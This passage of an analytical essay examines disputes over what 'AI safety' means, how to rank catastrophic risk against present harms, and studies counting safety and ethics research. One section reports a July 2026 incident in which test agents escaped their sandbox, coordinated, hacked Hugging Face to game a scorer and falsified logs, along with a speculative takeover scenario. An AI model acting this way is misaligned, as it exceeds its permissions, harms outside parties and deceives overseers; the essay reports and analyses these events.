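The critics have not persuaded everyone to adopt their definition of safety, but people with different definitions have still worked together, which is why Wang calls safety a boundary object. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer introduced that term in a 1989 study of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. Trappers sold the museum animals, amateur naturalists wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife, and the director wanted evidence for his theories about evolution. They could all use the same labelled specimen without agreeing on what it was for.

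The vagueness of "safety" is useful to others besides the civil rights advocates who got a place in Biden's executive order. Wang notes that security officials can present limits on China's access to advanced chips as a safety measure, since the chips train powerful models. Companies can group customer privacy, lessons for teenagers and tests for biological weapons together as "safety".

Researchers also benefit from the field's ambiguities. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (2026) draws on safety experiments, co-author networks and job advertisements to argue that these ambiguities are productive because they create a "trading zone" in which universities, companies, non-profits and governments exchange people and money. A computer scientist can move between a university and a company because both recognise her work as safety research.

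Because "safety" is vague, people may not notice when their aims conflict. Wang points out that tension with China could increase the risk of catastrophe as much as chip controls reduce it, yet calling the controls a safety measure hides this trade-off. Safety projects also compete for limited budgets, since a team that spends its year on cyberattacks cannot spend the same year on tenant screening. Wang wants people to treat the meaning of safety as open to dispute, and the best time to dispute it is before budgets are set.

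### What influence says about truth

Ahmed and colleagues explain how beliefs spread, but this does not show whether those beliefs are true. Small expert networks have sometimes given governments good advice. In the 1960s, a group of American scientists and strategists argued that defences against nuclear missiles would make both superpowers build more missiles to get through them. They had access to officials and talked to Soviet scientists at private conferences. In 1972 the two governments limited such defences by treaty.

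A community's closeness does affect how much its agreement counts as evidence. If 100 forecasters make independent errors, their average is much more reliable than one person's guess. If they have read the same posts and argued with the same friends, many of them will be wrong in the same direction. When the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ, a group of n is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

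independent forecasters. For 100 people and a correlation of 0.5, this is 100 / 50.5, or about two. The 0.5 is only an assumption, but it shows why a long list of signatures may add little to the first few names. Critics of AI safety who share conferences and reading lists deserve the same discount.

Transformer gives reasons to think the overlap is considerable. To join the Alignment Forum, an important venue for the field, researchers must earn the trust of existing members, and working professionally on alignment is not enough to earn it. When David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, one answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. There are also practical reasons for not publishing there. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, complains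 that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a long time in a field that changes so quickly.

Funding may add to the distortion. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics* argues that donors can buy prestige for a subject and make it a research priority before scholars have judged it important. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* finds that donors working on extreme AI risks concentrate unusually heavily on technical issues rather than social ones. Both are good reasons to question how the field divides its effort. But who funds research into a danger doesn't determine whether the danger is real, so researchers still have to check the evidence for each one.

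Company money, by contrast, may lead researchers to understate the danger. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and a former researcher there said that optimistic claims about AI were held to a much lower standard than warnings. Hendrix quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited a journal issue on AI and power, as saying that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what computer scientists can publish. Readers therefore cannot correct for bias just by assuming that the danger is smaller than researchers say.

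The better remedy is to let unsympathetic people examine the evidence. Some researchers compare current studies of "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Herbert Terrace believed his chimpanzee, Nim, was forming sentences until he studied the video recordings and saw that Nim was mostly copying his trainers. The evidence for scheming may turn out to be stronger, but outsiders need the transcripts to check it.

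### How broad a definition can become

If the narrow definition reflects the interests of a small group, the obvious alternative is to include every harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend this view, the Safety Conception, in *What Is AI Safety?*. They regret that people reserve the term "AI safety" for catastrophes from future systems. They also regret that people treat the field as a branch of safety engineering, which puts them partly at odds with Dobbe. They think people should judge each project on its merits instead of dismissing some as outside the field.

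Such a definition covers both the engineer who stops a model from helping to make nerve gas and the one who stops a delivery robot from blocking the pavement, so a funder can't use it to choose between them. A broad field can still set priorities. Medicine includes both acne and cancer, and health economists compare diseases by the years of healthy life people lose to them. AI harms are harder to compare, because nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe and a humiliating decision by a welfare office takes away no measurable years of life. Under the broad definition, people can at least argue about how much each harm matters, when they might otherwise argue about whether it counts as safety.

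A broad definition of safety causes more trouble when someone makes a promise. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to aligning superintelligent systems, and outsiders could ask whether the team working on that problem received it. If the company had pledged the same amount to "safety" in the broadest sense, it could have counted the computing power used by its spam filters. A funder or a legislature can adopt the broad definition and avoid this loophole by budgeting for specific harms rather than for safety as a whole.

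### New rules for evidence

Another response to the critics is to raise the standard of proof. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026), Keivan Navaie proposed eight principles for research that claims to make AI safer. Researchers would publish their plans, data and code, report failed experiments and disclose who paid them. For any major safety claim, they would commission at least one independent team to try to break the result, and publish that team's criticism alongside the paper. They could withhold dangerous or commercially confidential details if they listed what was missing, explained why and offered a way to get access. Reviewers would score a paper from 0 to 2 on each principle.

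Navaie tested some simpler measures on ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but only four reported worst-case or adversarial tests, and all four came from areas that study such testing. None cited an independent check of its central claim. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers that cite one is 0 to 27.8%, so Navaie concludes that independent checking cannot be common.

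This pilot is weak evidence that AI safety is unusually bad. Navaie scored all ten papers himself, and a larger study with a second scorer is still under way. The measure is also so strict that most papers in chemistry or psychology would probably fail it, since authors usually publish before anyone else has had a chance to repeat their work. But there is a case for hostile checking whatever the pilot found, because close-knit communities and companies that test their own products need outside checks more than most.

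The principles would do less to address Lazar and Nelson's concerns. They would improve the answers to researchers' questions without giving anyone new a say in choosing the questions. A study of deceptive models could satisfy every principle while nobody examined the government that uses an obedient one. Strict rules could also narrow the field further. A rich laboratory can pay a second team to challenge its results, but a small group in Kampala probably cannot, so funders who adopt the rules would need to pay for the replications too.

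## The case for putting catastrophic risk first

Someone can accept that AI companies have too much power and that their products already injure people, yet still think the next research grant should go towards preventing a catastrophe. Survivors of a biased hospital program or an abusive police force can sue, organise and change the law. Human extinction would leave no one to do this, and a permanent loss of control over AI might leave survivors unable to change anything.

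Extinction would kill the content moderator in Nairobi along with the executive in San Francisco. It would also end every struggle against colonialism, because nobody would be left to free. Societies usually learn about safety from accidents. Engineers could study the Warsaw landing and apply the lessons to other planes, but nobody would survive extinction to learn from it, so people would have to do the safety work beforehand.

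*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) describes how people could lose control of an AI system. Developers reward a system for behaviour they want, but they cannot specify everything they want, and human raters sometimes approve of bad behaviour by mistake. The system may therefore learn a goal that nobody intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after being switched off, so a capable system could have a reason to resist shutdown even without hostility towards people. Researchers would need to address this problem before a system could resist successfully.

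Critics answer that catastrophic AI risk is speculative. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article, criticizes *Nature*'s editors. Its title sums up the risk-management rule that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Homeowners follow this rule when they insure against fire, although most houses never burn down, but they limit how much they spend on insurance. The rule shows that an unlikely catastrophe deserves attention, but working out how much requires a calculation.

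### What the ranking depends on

Suppose a funder can afford one of two projects. The first would fix the hospital program from the earlier example, which kills 1,000 patients a year. The project has a 50% chance of success, and without it hospitals would keep the program for ten years, so it saves 5,000 lives on average. The second project is research on controlling advanced AI. The funder believes there is a 1% chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people, and that the research would remove one ten-thousandth of that risk. The expected number of lives saved is:

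8,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.0001 = 8,000

The control research comes first, but changing a single assumption can reverse the order.

| Assumption changed | Control research | Hospital project | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 5,000 | Control research |
| Chance of catastrophe is 5% | 40,000 | 5,000 | Control research |
| Chance of catastrophe is 0.1% | 800 | 5,000 | Hospital project |
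| Research removes one part in 100,000 of the risk | 800 | 5,000 | Hospital project |
| Deaths among people already being harmed count double | 8,000 | 10,000 | Hospital project |

The 5% is the median answer from a survey that asked machine-learning researchers how likely outcomes as bad as extinction would be if AI reaches human level. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites this survey as the usual source for such estimates. The other numbers are invented.

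Public arguments mostly concern the probability of catastrophe, but tractability, the share of the risk that a project removes, matters just as much and is harder to estimate. The hospitals' death records would show whether the first project had worked, but if no catastrophe happens, nobody will know whether the control research prevented one. The research could even increase the risk, for example by reassuring executives who then release a more dangerous model. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Daniel Filan, a METR researcher, who says that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong.

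The extra weight for people already being harmed also needs a justification. One possible justification is that the hospitals are wronging these patients now, and many people think stopping an injustice is more urgent than reducing a risk of equal size. Someone who puts catastrophe first can reply that these patients would also die in the catastrophe. In the example, the hospital project is the better choice only if a death among people already being harmed counts more than 1.6 times as much as another death.

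Longtermists would also count the people who will never be born if humanity dies out. Counting 100 billion of them would raise the research project's total from 8,000 to 108,000, and the extra weight would then have to exceed 21. But the original 8,000 are all alive today, so a funder can reject longtermism, along with anything it inherited from eugenics, and still put catastrophic risk first.

The calculation ranks options for the next grant, not the whole budget. The first teams to study a problem usually take the most promising ideas, so later teams achieve less. In this example, once another catastrophic-risk project would remove less than one part in 16,000 of the risk, the hospital project comes first. So even a funder who fully accepts the argument may fund both kinds of work.

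### Why poorer countries could be hit hardest

In a 2024 paper they led, Abungu and Iradukunda argue that people in the Global South have more to fear than most from "highly capable AI", meaning systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people. At the time, they expected such systems within five to ten years. Critics often present catastrophic risk as a preoccupation of rich countries, but Abungu and Iradukunda had both worked with the ILINA Program, which Abungu coordinated, and the team also included a researcher at Strathmore University in Nairobi.

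Many poorer countries have relied on cheap labour to attract foreign business. A company that now pays for telemarketing abroad could automate the work and bring it home, and companies could later use robots to do the same with factory jobs. AI could also make wars worse. Outside powers have already been accused of supplying drones to the factions in Sudan, and they could supply AI weapons too. AI would let a dictator rely on fewer soldiers and censors, and it would be less likely than people to disobey him out of conscience. Citizens would have trouble resisting him where courts are corrupt and data protection laws are weak.

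Abungu and colleagues also expect more manipulation, because surveys find greater trust in AI in countries such as Brazil, India and South Africa. They add that people with less education are more likely to believe false scientific claims. The education finding is weaker evidence, since a person who can spot a false claim about vaccines may still trust a chatbot that has been friendly for months.

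They share the decolonial scholars' worry that RLHF favours Western values, but they doubt Varshney's remedy of retuning a model on local data, which they think would do little to change its foundations. The sixth danger is mass death, possibly extinction, from a misaligned system. They call it particularly unjust for people in the Global South to die from a technology that mainly benefits the countries that built it.

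Only this last danger fully supports putting extinction first. The other five already exist in milder forms, and more capable AI could make them much worse. A funder worried about AI-assisted dictatorship could fund research on future systems, but could also pay lawyers to challenge the police cameras in Uganda today. The paper shows that one argument can address both coloniality and catastrophe, since unequal power helps determine who would suffer most.

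Abungu and colleagues think domestic rules have limited effect, because people can use VPNs to reach foreign models. They want governments to appoint experts on highly capable AI and form coalitions to press AI companies and Western states while the systems are still in development. Abungu, Malonza and Adan had already argued in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023) that Global South countries could influence the governance of catastrophic risk. Abungu and colleagues may be too pessimistic about regulators in the 2024 paper, where they say they knew of none in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its society. In July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI, and it lifted the order only after Meta agreed to tell users and let them refuse.

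### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

Until recently, most evidence that AI systems might escape control came from theory and small experiments. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing, each a copy of a model working through a long task by itself, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

To test how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, OpenAI ran them with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to work separately and without open access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, some of which may have had no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks started looking for ways to cheat. They turned a shared server into a message board, reached the internet and then attacked outside companies.

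OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the test's answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check whether they had found each answer by the intended method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

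Some agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task and continued anyway. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, and another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. Agents also falsified records of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only in small tests. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) adds in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer and rarely seemed to want to deceive humans.

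The agents' attack on Hugging Face is the best public evidence so far for one part of the argument about catastrophic risk. No human told the agents to break into another company, and some of them sought access and passwords because these might be useful to the group later. This resembles the behaviour predicted by the theory that a system pursuing almost any goal will look for resources. The agents also kept going for days, and OpenAI's alarms led it to the activity only on 19 July, more than a week after the attack began.

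The incident is much weaker evidence about the later steps towards catastrophe. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in METR's findings suggests that they were trying to preserve themselves or rule anyone. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). The agents also got in one another's way, and OpenAI says the group "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence". OpenAI stopped them once it understood what was happening.

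How far the incident should change a funder's mind depends on how surprising it would be in a world that was not heading for catastrophe. Suppose the funder from the earlier example thinks such a breach had a 60% chance of happening by now if AI will eventually cause a catastrophe, and a 20% chance otherwise. The 1% estimate should then rise to:

(0.01 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 0.03

The expected benefit of control research rises from 8,000 lives to about 24,000. But if the funder thinks the breach was equally likely in both cases, because careless companies have security failures anyway, the estimate should stay at 8,000.

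Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, draws a far more alarming conclusion. Writing for herself in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she says the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that within six months agents will be able to secretly keep copies of themselves running inside an AI company. Those copies could recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring until they controlled its research. Her judgement deserves weight because she read the evidence and had expected something much milder. But "halfway" describes how much the agents' behaviour has changed, and the remaining steps may be harder. A takeover would require agents to fool people who were looking for them, which these agents seldom tried to do.

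Other readers suspected a publicity stunt. One commentator quoted in SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* said the story let OpenAI show off frightening capabilities while appearing responsible. METR's outside investigation makes it hard to believe that OpenAI invented the breach. METR took no payment, although it accepted free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. However, OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and could remove confidential information, and the investigators had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable to read most of the material.

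This was not an isolated failure. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many times agents behaved properly.

Critics who study institutions can also learn from the breach. In late May, some OpenAI staff had noticed an agent using a message board, but the leaders who dealt with a related failure on 5 July did not understand its importance. Better training might have made the agents less likely to cheat, but OpenAI might also have stopped them six weeks earlier if its staff and leaders had communicated better. Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI ran the test.

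### Does existential risk distract from present harm?

Many critics think talk of extinction draws effort away from helping people AI is already hurting. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe this as a claim about three limited resources: attention, funding and talent. The best experiments so far have tested only the claim about attention.

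Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news items about existential risks from AI. Others read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

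The existential headlines made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12-point rise was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate risks, these ratings should have fallen.

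One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. In the third study, which had more participants, their ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance. Reading a few headlines probably does not consistently make people care less about present harm. In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

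*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on a forum popular with safety researchers, treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. Hoes is more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present problems. Reading five headlines is very different from living through years of news coverage. A person can also give two dangers nine points each, but a foundation has to divide its money between them.

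Campaigners against extinction risk may need to talk about present harms to win public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They concluded that concern rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, and that campaigns centred on extinction have not mobilised people for long. Some safety advocates therefore fear that present harms will distract from extinction risk. Anton Leicht, a commentator quoted by Transformer, worries that a popular movement would take up everyone's concerns about AI and drop existential risk.

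Whether work on catastrophic risk takes money and staff from work on present harms depends on what would have happened otherwise. Coefficient Giving spent $205 million on work on advanced AI, but that figure does not show what the money would otherwise have funded. Coefficient also funds global health, so the alternative to a grant for control research might have been malaria nets rather than an audit of hiring software. When companies hired safety researchers while cutting their trust and safety teams, the hiring may have caused the cuts, or executives may have made the cuts anyway to save money.

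Publication counts also cannot settle whether concern about catastrophic risk distracts from present harms. Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. These totals are not evidence that safety has crowded out ethics, but nobody knows how many ethics papers there would have been without the interest in safety. A better test would be to track foundations and companies before and after they took up catastrophic risk, and compare them with similar organisations that did not, to see whether spending and jobs devoted to present harms fell. Until someone does this, the claim of distraction remains unresolved for budgets, though it is doubtful for public opinion.

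### Power as a subject of safety research

The critics' complaint that safety researchers ignore power has become less accurate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that humanity could lose control without any AI system rebelling. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI filled most of these roles, governments and companies would have less reason to serve people. A government that collected its revenue from automated companies, for example, could ignore a general strike. Each step might look sensible to those who took it, yet people could end up unable to reverse the result.

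*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about people who seize power deliberately. A coup normally needs many helpers, who can refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, special forces refused to storm the parliament, and the coup collapsed. An army of AI systems loyal to one leader would remove this obstacle. Davidson and colleagues also worry that someone could train a hidden loyalty into systems that others rely on, or keep the most powerful models for a small group. They propose training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for secret loyalties and giving several institutions access to advanced capabilities.

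Safety researchers have also examined their own community's power. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, called the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students, and favours people who share its concerns when giving out jobs and grants. Ngo gives several reasons for this, including a sense of urgency and a habit of judging actions by their consequences.

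Expected-value reasoning helps explain this habit. If removing one ten-thousandth of a risk saves 8,000 lives on average, a job in a ministry or a seat on a company's board can look like a duty. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether someone wants power to save humanity or for its own sake. Ngo thinks they are right to be wary, and he counts the AI ethics community's question about "whose values" AI will follow among the predictable reactions. He recommends informing the public, building institutions that keep power from becoming too concentrated, and giving up the idea that it is the AI safety community's job to ensure a good outcome. A commenter on his post doubts that this would prevent a backlash in the United States, where almost any prominent issue becomes partisan.

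### Future concentration and existing domination

Decolonial scholars would still object to where this research begins. People who study AI-enabled coups mostly want to protect existing checks and balances, which have never given much protection to the people decolonial scholars study. If Congress, the courts and independent auditors all got access to an American company's most powerful model, it would be harder for a president or chief executive to seize power in Washington, but a Kenyan who labels data for the company would have no more say over it than before.

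Colonial history also complicates the argument about gradual disempowerment. Colonial governments depended heavily on African labour, and often forced Africans to work rather than giving them the vote. People whose labour is needed may still be ignored, but they can withhold it. In 1947 railway workers in French West Africa went on strike for more than five months and won many of their demands. A government or company that could have run the trains without them would have had little reason to negotiate.

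Scholars trying to prevent a coup and decolonial scholars could therefore support some of the same measures, such as outside audits and limits on automated policing, but they would disagree about what else is necessary. The first group would count a project as a success if it kept today's distribution of power from getting worse, while decolonial scholars would ask who gets back what they have already lost. The order of work also matters, because automation could take away workers' leverage before they have used it to gain any control. The data workers who voted to form a union in Nairobi in 2023, for example, can bargain only while companies need them.

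## Which harms published safety research studies

AI safety researchers and their critics disagree partly about values, such as how to weigh a future catastrophe against a present injustice, and partly about facts. If safety researchers really ignore racism, surveillance and exploited labour, their publications should reflect that. Several teams have counted the papers, and their results look contradictory, mainly because the teams defined safety differently.

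### How Silva and Oduro tested the claim

Silva and Oduro made the most direct test. They collected the papers that ten conferences accepted for their main programmes between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three language processing, and three ethics and society. After dropping 54 papers without a usable abstract, they had 69,290, only 2.5% of them from the ethics and society conferences.

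A language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek used titles and abstracts to classify every paper as ethics, safety (in the narrow sense), reliability, or general machine learning. Doubtful cases had to be classed as ethics or safety, because a later check could remove a wrongly kept paper but could not recover a lost one. This left 8,374 papers. A second version of the model then discarded those in which ethics or safety was only a side issue. For the rest, it recorded the topic, methods and evidence, and how the abstract treated race. The final set contained 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

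The table compares each of their three predictions from Wynter's theory with what they found.

| Prediction | Result that would refute it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Research on racial harm stays out of the conferences where safety research grows | Race-focused papers rise at machine-learning and language conferences alongside safety papers | 55% of race-focused papers appeared at the three ethics conferences |
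| Safety researchers rely on measurements of models | They use participants, deployed systems and audits about as often as ethics researchers do | 1.1% of safety papers used data from participants, against 9.8% of ethics papers |
| Researchers describe racial harm as bias, not as a safety problem | Abstracts describe it in safety terms | 3 of 254 race-focused papers did so |

Safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 (34 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (1,282 papers). Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%, and safety papers overtook them in 2025. Only 11.3% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics papers.

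Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, six of them only as a property of a dataset. Of the other two, one presented a method that examines the internals of image generators and can also reveal bias, and the other drew on Indigenous thought to discuss the control of AGI. No safety paper named Black or African-diaspora communities.

A count of zero does not prove that the underlying rate is zero. Silva and Oduro used the Wilson interval, which contains every rate that is reasonably compatible with the count. When researchers find no cases among n papers, a rate p is compatible if it lies within 1.96 standard errors of zero:

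p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Squaring both sides and dividing by p gives p ≤ 3.84(1 − p) / n. Solving for p gives the upper bound:

p ≤ 3.84 / (n + 3.84) = 3.84 / 2,185.84 ≈ 0.0018

At this rate of 0.18%, we would expect about four of the 2,182 papers to name Black communities, and the chance of finding none would be about 2%.

The interval allows for chance but not for a model that misreads abstracts. To check for misreadings, Silva and Oduro gave samples to Gemma, a language model from a different family, with the same instructions. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper in 98% of cases. On whether ethics or safety was one of a paper's main aims, they agreed in 85% of cases. That is less impressive than it sounds. Most papers pass this check, so two models guessing at random in the same proportions would have agreed in about 72% of cases. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement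 beyond chance, is therefore modest:

(0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.46

Kappa was much higher, at 0.91, for whether an abstract named Black communities.

One of the two researchers then judged the 131 cases where the models' labels differed, and agreed with the original label in 96 of them. Nobody checked the cases where the labels matched, so any mistakes the models shared are still in the data. The review also showed that the original model could miss a community that an abstract only implied, for example by referring to "dark-skinned patients". The true number of safety papers about Black people may therefore be slightly above zero.

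### Which results follow from the instructions

Silva and Oduro instructed the model to class research on social bias in language models as ethics, unless a paper treated the bias mainly as a safety problem, for instance by testing a chatbot's guardrails. Because this rule could produce some of their results, they rely on three measures that they describe as independent of the class labels: how often safety papers mention race, which words abstracts use for racial harm, and where race-focused papers appear. Only the last is close to independent.

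How often safety papers mention race depends on which papers count as safety papers. If a researcher finds that a chatbot suggests lower salaries for job applicants with typically Black names, her paper is classified as ethics under the instructions, so it can't count as a safety paper that mentions race. About 79 race-focused papers in the collection study language models or other generative systems. If all of them moved to safety, the race-focused share of safety papers would rise from 0.1% to about 3.5%, while the share of ethics papers would fall from 6.0% to 4.2%. Moving them all would be extreme, but the calculation shows that a single rule could account for most of the gap.

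A somewhat fairer test is to look only at the 91 safety papers that the model assigned to "harm and trustworthiness evaluations", the one safety topic whose definition includes biased and unfair outputs. None of them treated race as a central or substantial subject. However, the model would probably have classified a paper mainly about race as ethics rather than safety before it assigned any topics.

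The vocabulary measure is only partly independent of the class labels. The model recorded the words used for racial harm separately from the class, but its instructions included the class it had already assigned. An ethics label in the instructions may have made the model more likely to classify a paper's language as ethics vocabulary. Gemma received the same labels, so its 96% agreement on vocabulary cannot rule this out. It is also hard to write about discrimination without words such as "bias" and "fairness", which count as ethics vocabulary. Rerunning the 254 race-focused abstracts with the class hidden would be an easy way to test the labels' influence. It would probably not reverse the result, because 245 of the abstracts used ethics vocabulary and only three used any safety vocabulary.

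The count of race-focused papers by conference includes both ethics and safety papers, so it doesn't depend on where the line between the two is drawn. The ethics conferences published 139 of these papers, the language conferences 85 and the machine-learning conferences 30. But the model recorded race only for papers it had classed as ethics or safety. If it classed a study of a skin-cancer detector that fails on dark skin under reliability, the count missed that study. Adding 25 such papers from the other conferences would bring the ethics conferences' share below half.

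Race-focused papers are still concentrated at the ethics conferences, where they make up 8.1% of all papers, compared with 0.06% at the machine-learning conferences. The model would need to have missed more than 4,000 papers to close that gap. But researchers created the ethics conferences partly to publish such work, and machine-learning conferences publish little about race from anyone. The concentration is therefore better evidence about machine learning as a whole than about safety researchers.

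The evidence on growth is also weaker than Silva and Oduro suggest. Their prediction would fail if race-focused papers had increased at the technical conferences, but readers can't check this because the counts are given by year and by conference, not by year for each conference. Race-focused ethics papers grew fourfold, from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, while the total number of accepted papers nearly tripled. Some of the additional race-focused papers may have appeared at technical conferences.

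The comparison of 11.3% with 77.8% needs similar care. The instructions defined ethics as research on harm to people and groups, so most ethics papers were bound to mention it. They also told the model not to count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people, so a paper about preventing an engineered pandemic could count as mentioning none, even though the pandemic might kill millions. Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, also lowers the safety figure, because it makes up over a third of the safety papers and only 2% of interpretability papers mention harm to people. Without them, the safety figure would be about 16%, still far below the ethics figure.

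The prediction about methods has stronger support. Only 0.8% of safety papers drew on deployed systems and 0.4% on audits, compared with nearly 5% of ethics papers for each. But most ethics papers also relied on automated measurements. Silva and Oduro say that research documenting harm to Black communities relies on the kinds of evidence that safety research lacks. Of the 77 papers that name those communities, 21% used participants, 19% used deployed systems and 14% used audits. At least 46% used none of the three.

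### What conference papers leave out

Catastrophe is nearly as hard to find in the safety papers as race. Only 28 of them had one of these as their main topic:

- scheming and deception by models (14 papers)
- tests for dangerous capabilities (11)
- control, meaning ways to stop an untrustworthy model from doing damage (2)
- biological risk (1)

By contrast, 761 were about interpretability, 422 about red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 398 about training models to behave as intended. Silva and Oduro conclude that the field's peer-reviewed research hardly addresses the dangers the field cites when making its case to the public.

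This conclusion is too strong, because the count gives each paper a single main topic. A researcher who looks inside a model for signs of lying may hope to prevent a takeover, but the count would list her paper under interpretability. The count also leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports, so it would miss METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's own report. Because conferences are slow, some safety researchers avoid them, so a count of conference papers probably misses more work on catastrophic risk than on most other subjects.

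It is harder to say how these exclusions affect the count of papers on race. The collection omits the conferences' separate programmes for datasets and benchmarks, which might include tests of whether a model stereotypes Black women as well as tests of whether it can help make a pathogen. The count also relies only on abstracts, so it could miss a paper that trains a chatbot to refuse a dozen kinds of harmful request, including racist abuse, but doesn't mention race in its abstract. Still, authors put what they consider most important in the abstract, so the count shows how seldom safety researchers present race as their main concern.

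Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, included some of the missing company research, such as work from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They studied 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. With the help of a language model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, a category that included work on ethics and bias.

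Strauss and colleagues found that companies increasingly concentrate on aligning and testing models before release and leave research on ethics and bias to academics. They also searched for words connected with high-risk uses and harms, such as medicine, finance, hiring, misinformation and persuasion. These words appeared in 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 6% of the universities'. Hiring, advertising and marketing together accounted for the equivalent of five company papers, where a paper with half its authors at a company counts as half a paper. Adding company research therefore does little to fill the gap that critics describe.

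The claim that only academics now study bias may be exaggerated. The chart of papers by institution omits any category with fewer than ten papers, so each company could have published a few that don't appear. Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its test results. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched system cards and other technical documents from seven American and Chinese developers and found that discrimination and hate speech had been a main safety concern in them since 2022. They counted any discussion of a harm, whether or not the company did much about it. Together, the two studies suggest that companies check their own models for discriminatory output but publish little research on the subject.

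### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied the people in the two fields as well as the papers. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove papers whose main contribution was to neither field, which left 6,442. They called a paper pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and mixed otherwise. They labelled authors similarly, based on the papers each had written. They then linked every pair of coauthors, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection.

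They report that 83.1% of these links stay within one camp. They also give separate figures of 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. It may seem odd that the overall figure is higher than both, but an example shows why. Suppose 100 links join a safety author to an ethics author, 277 join two safety authors and 214 join two ethics authors. The three percentages are then:

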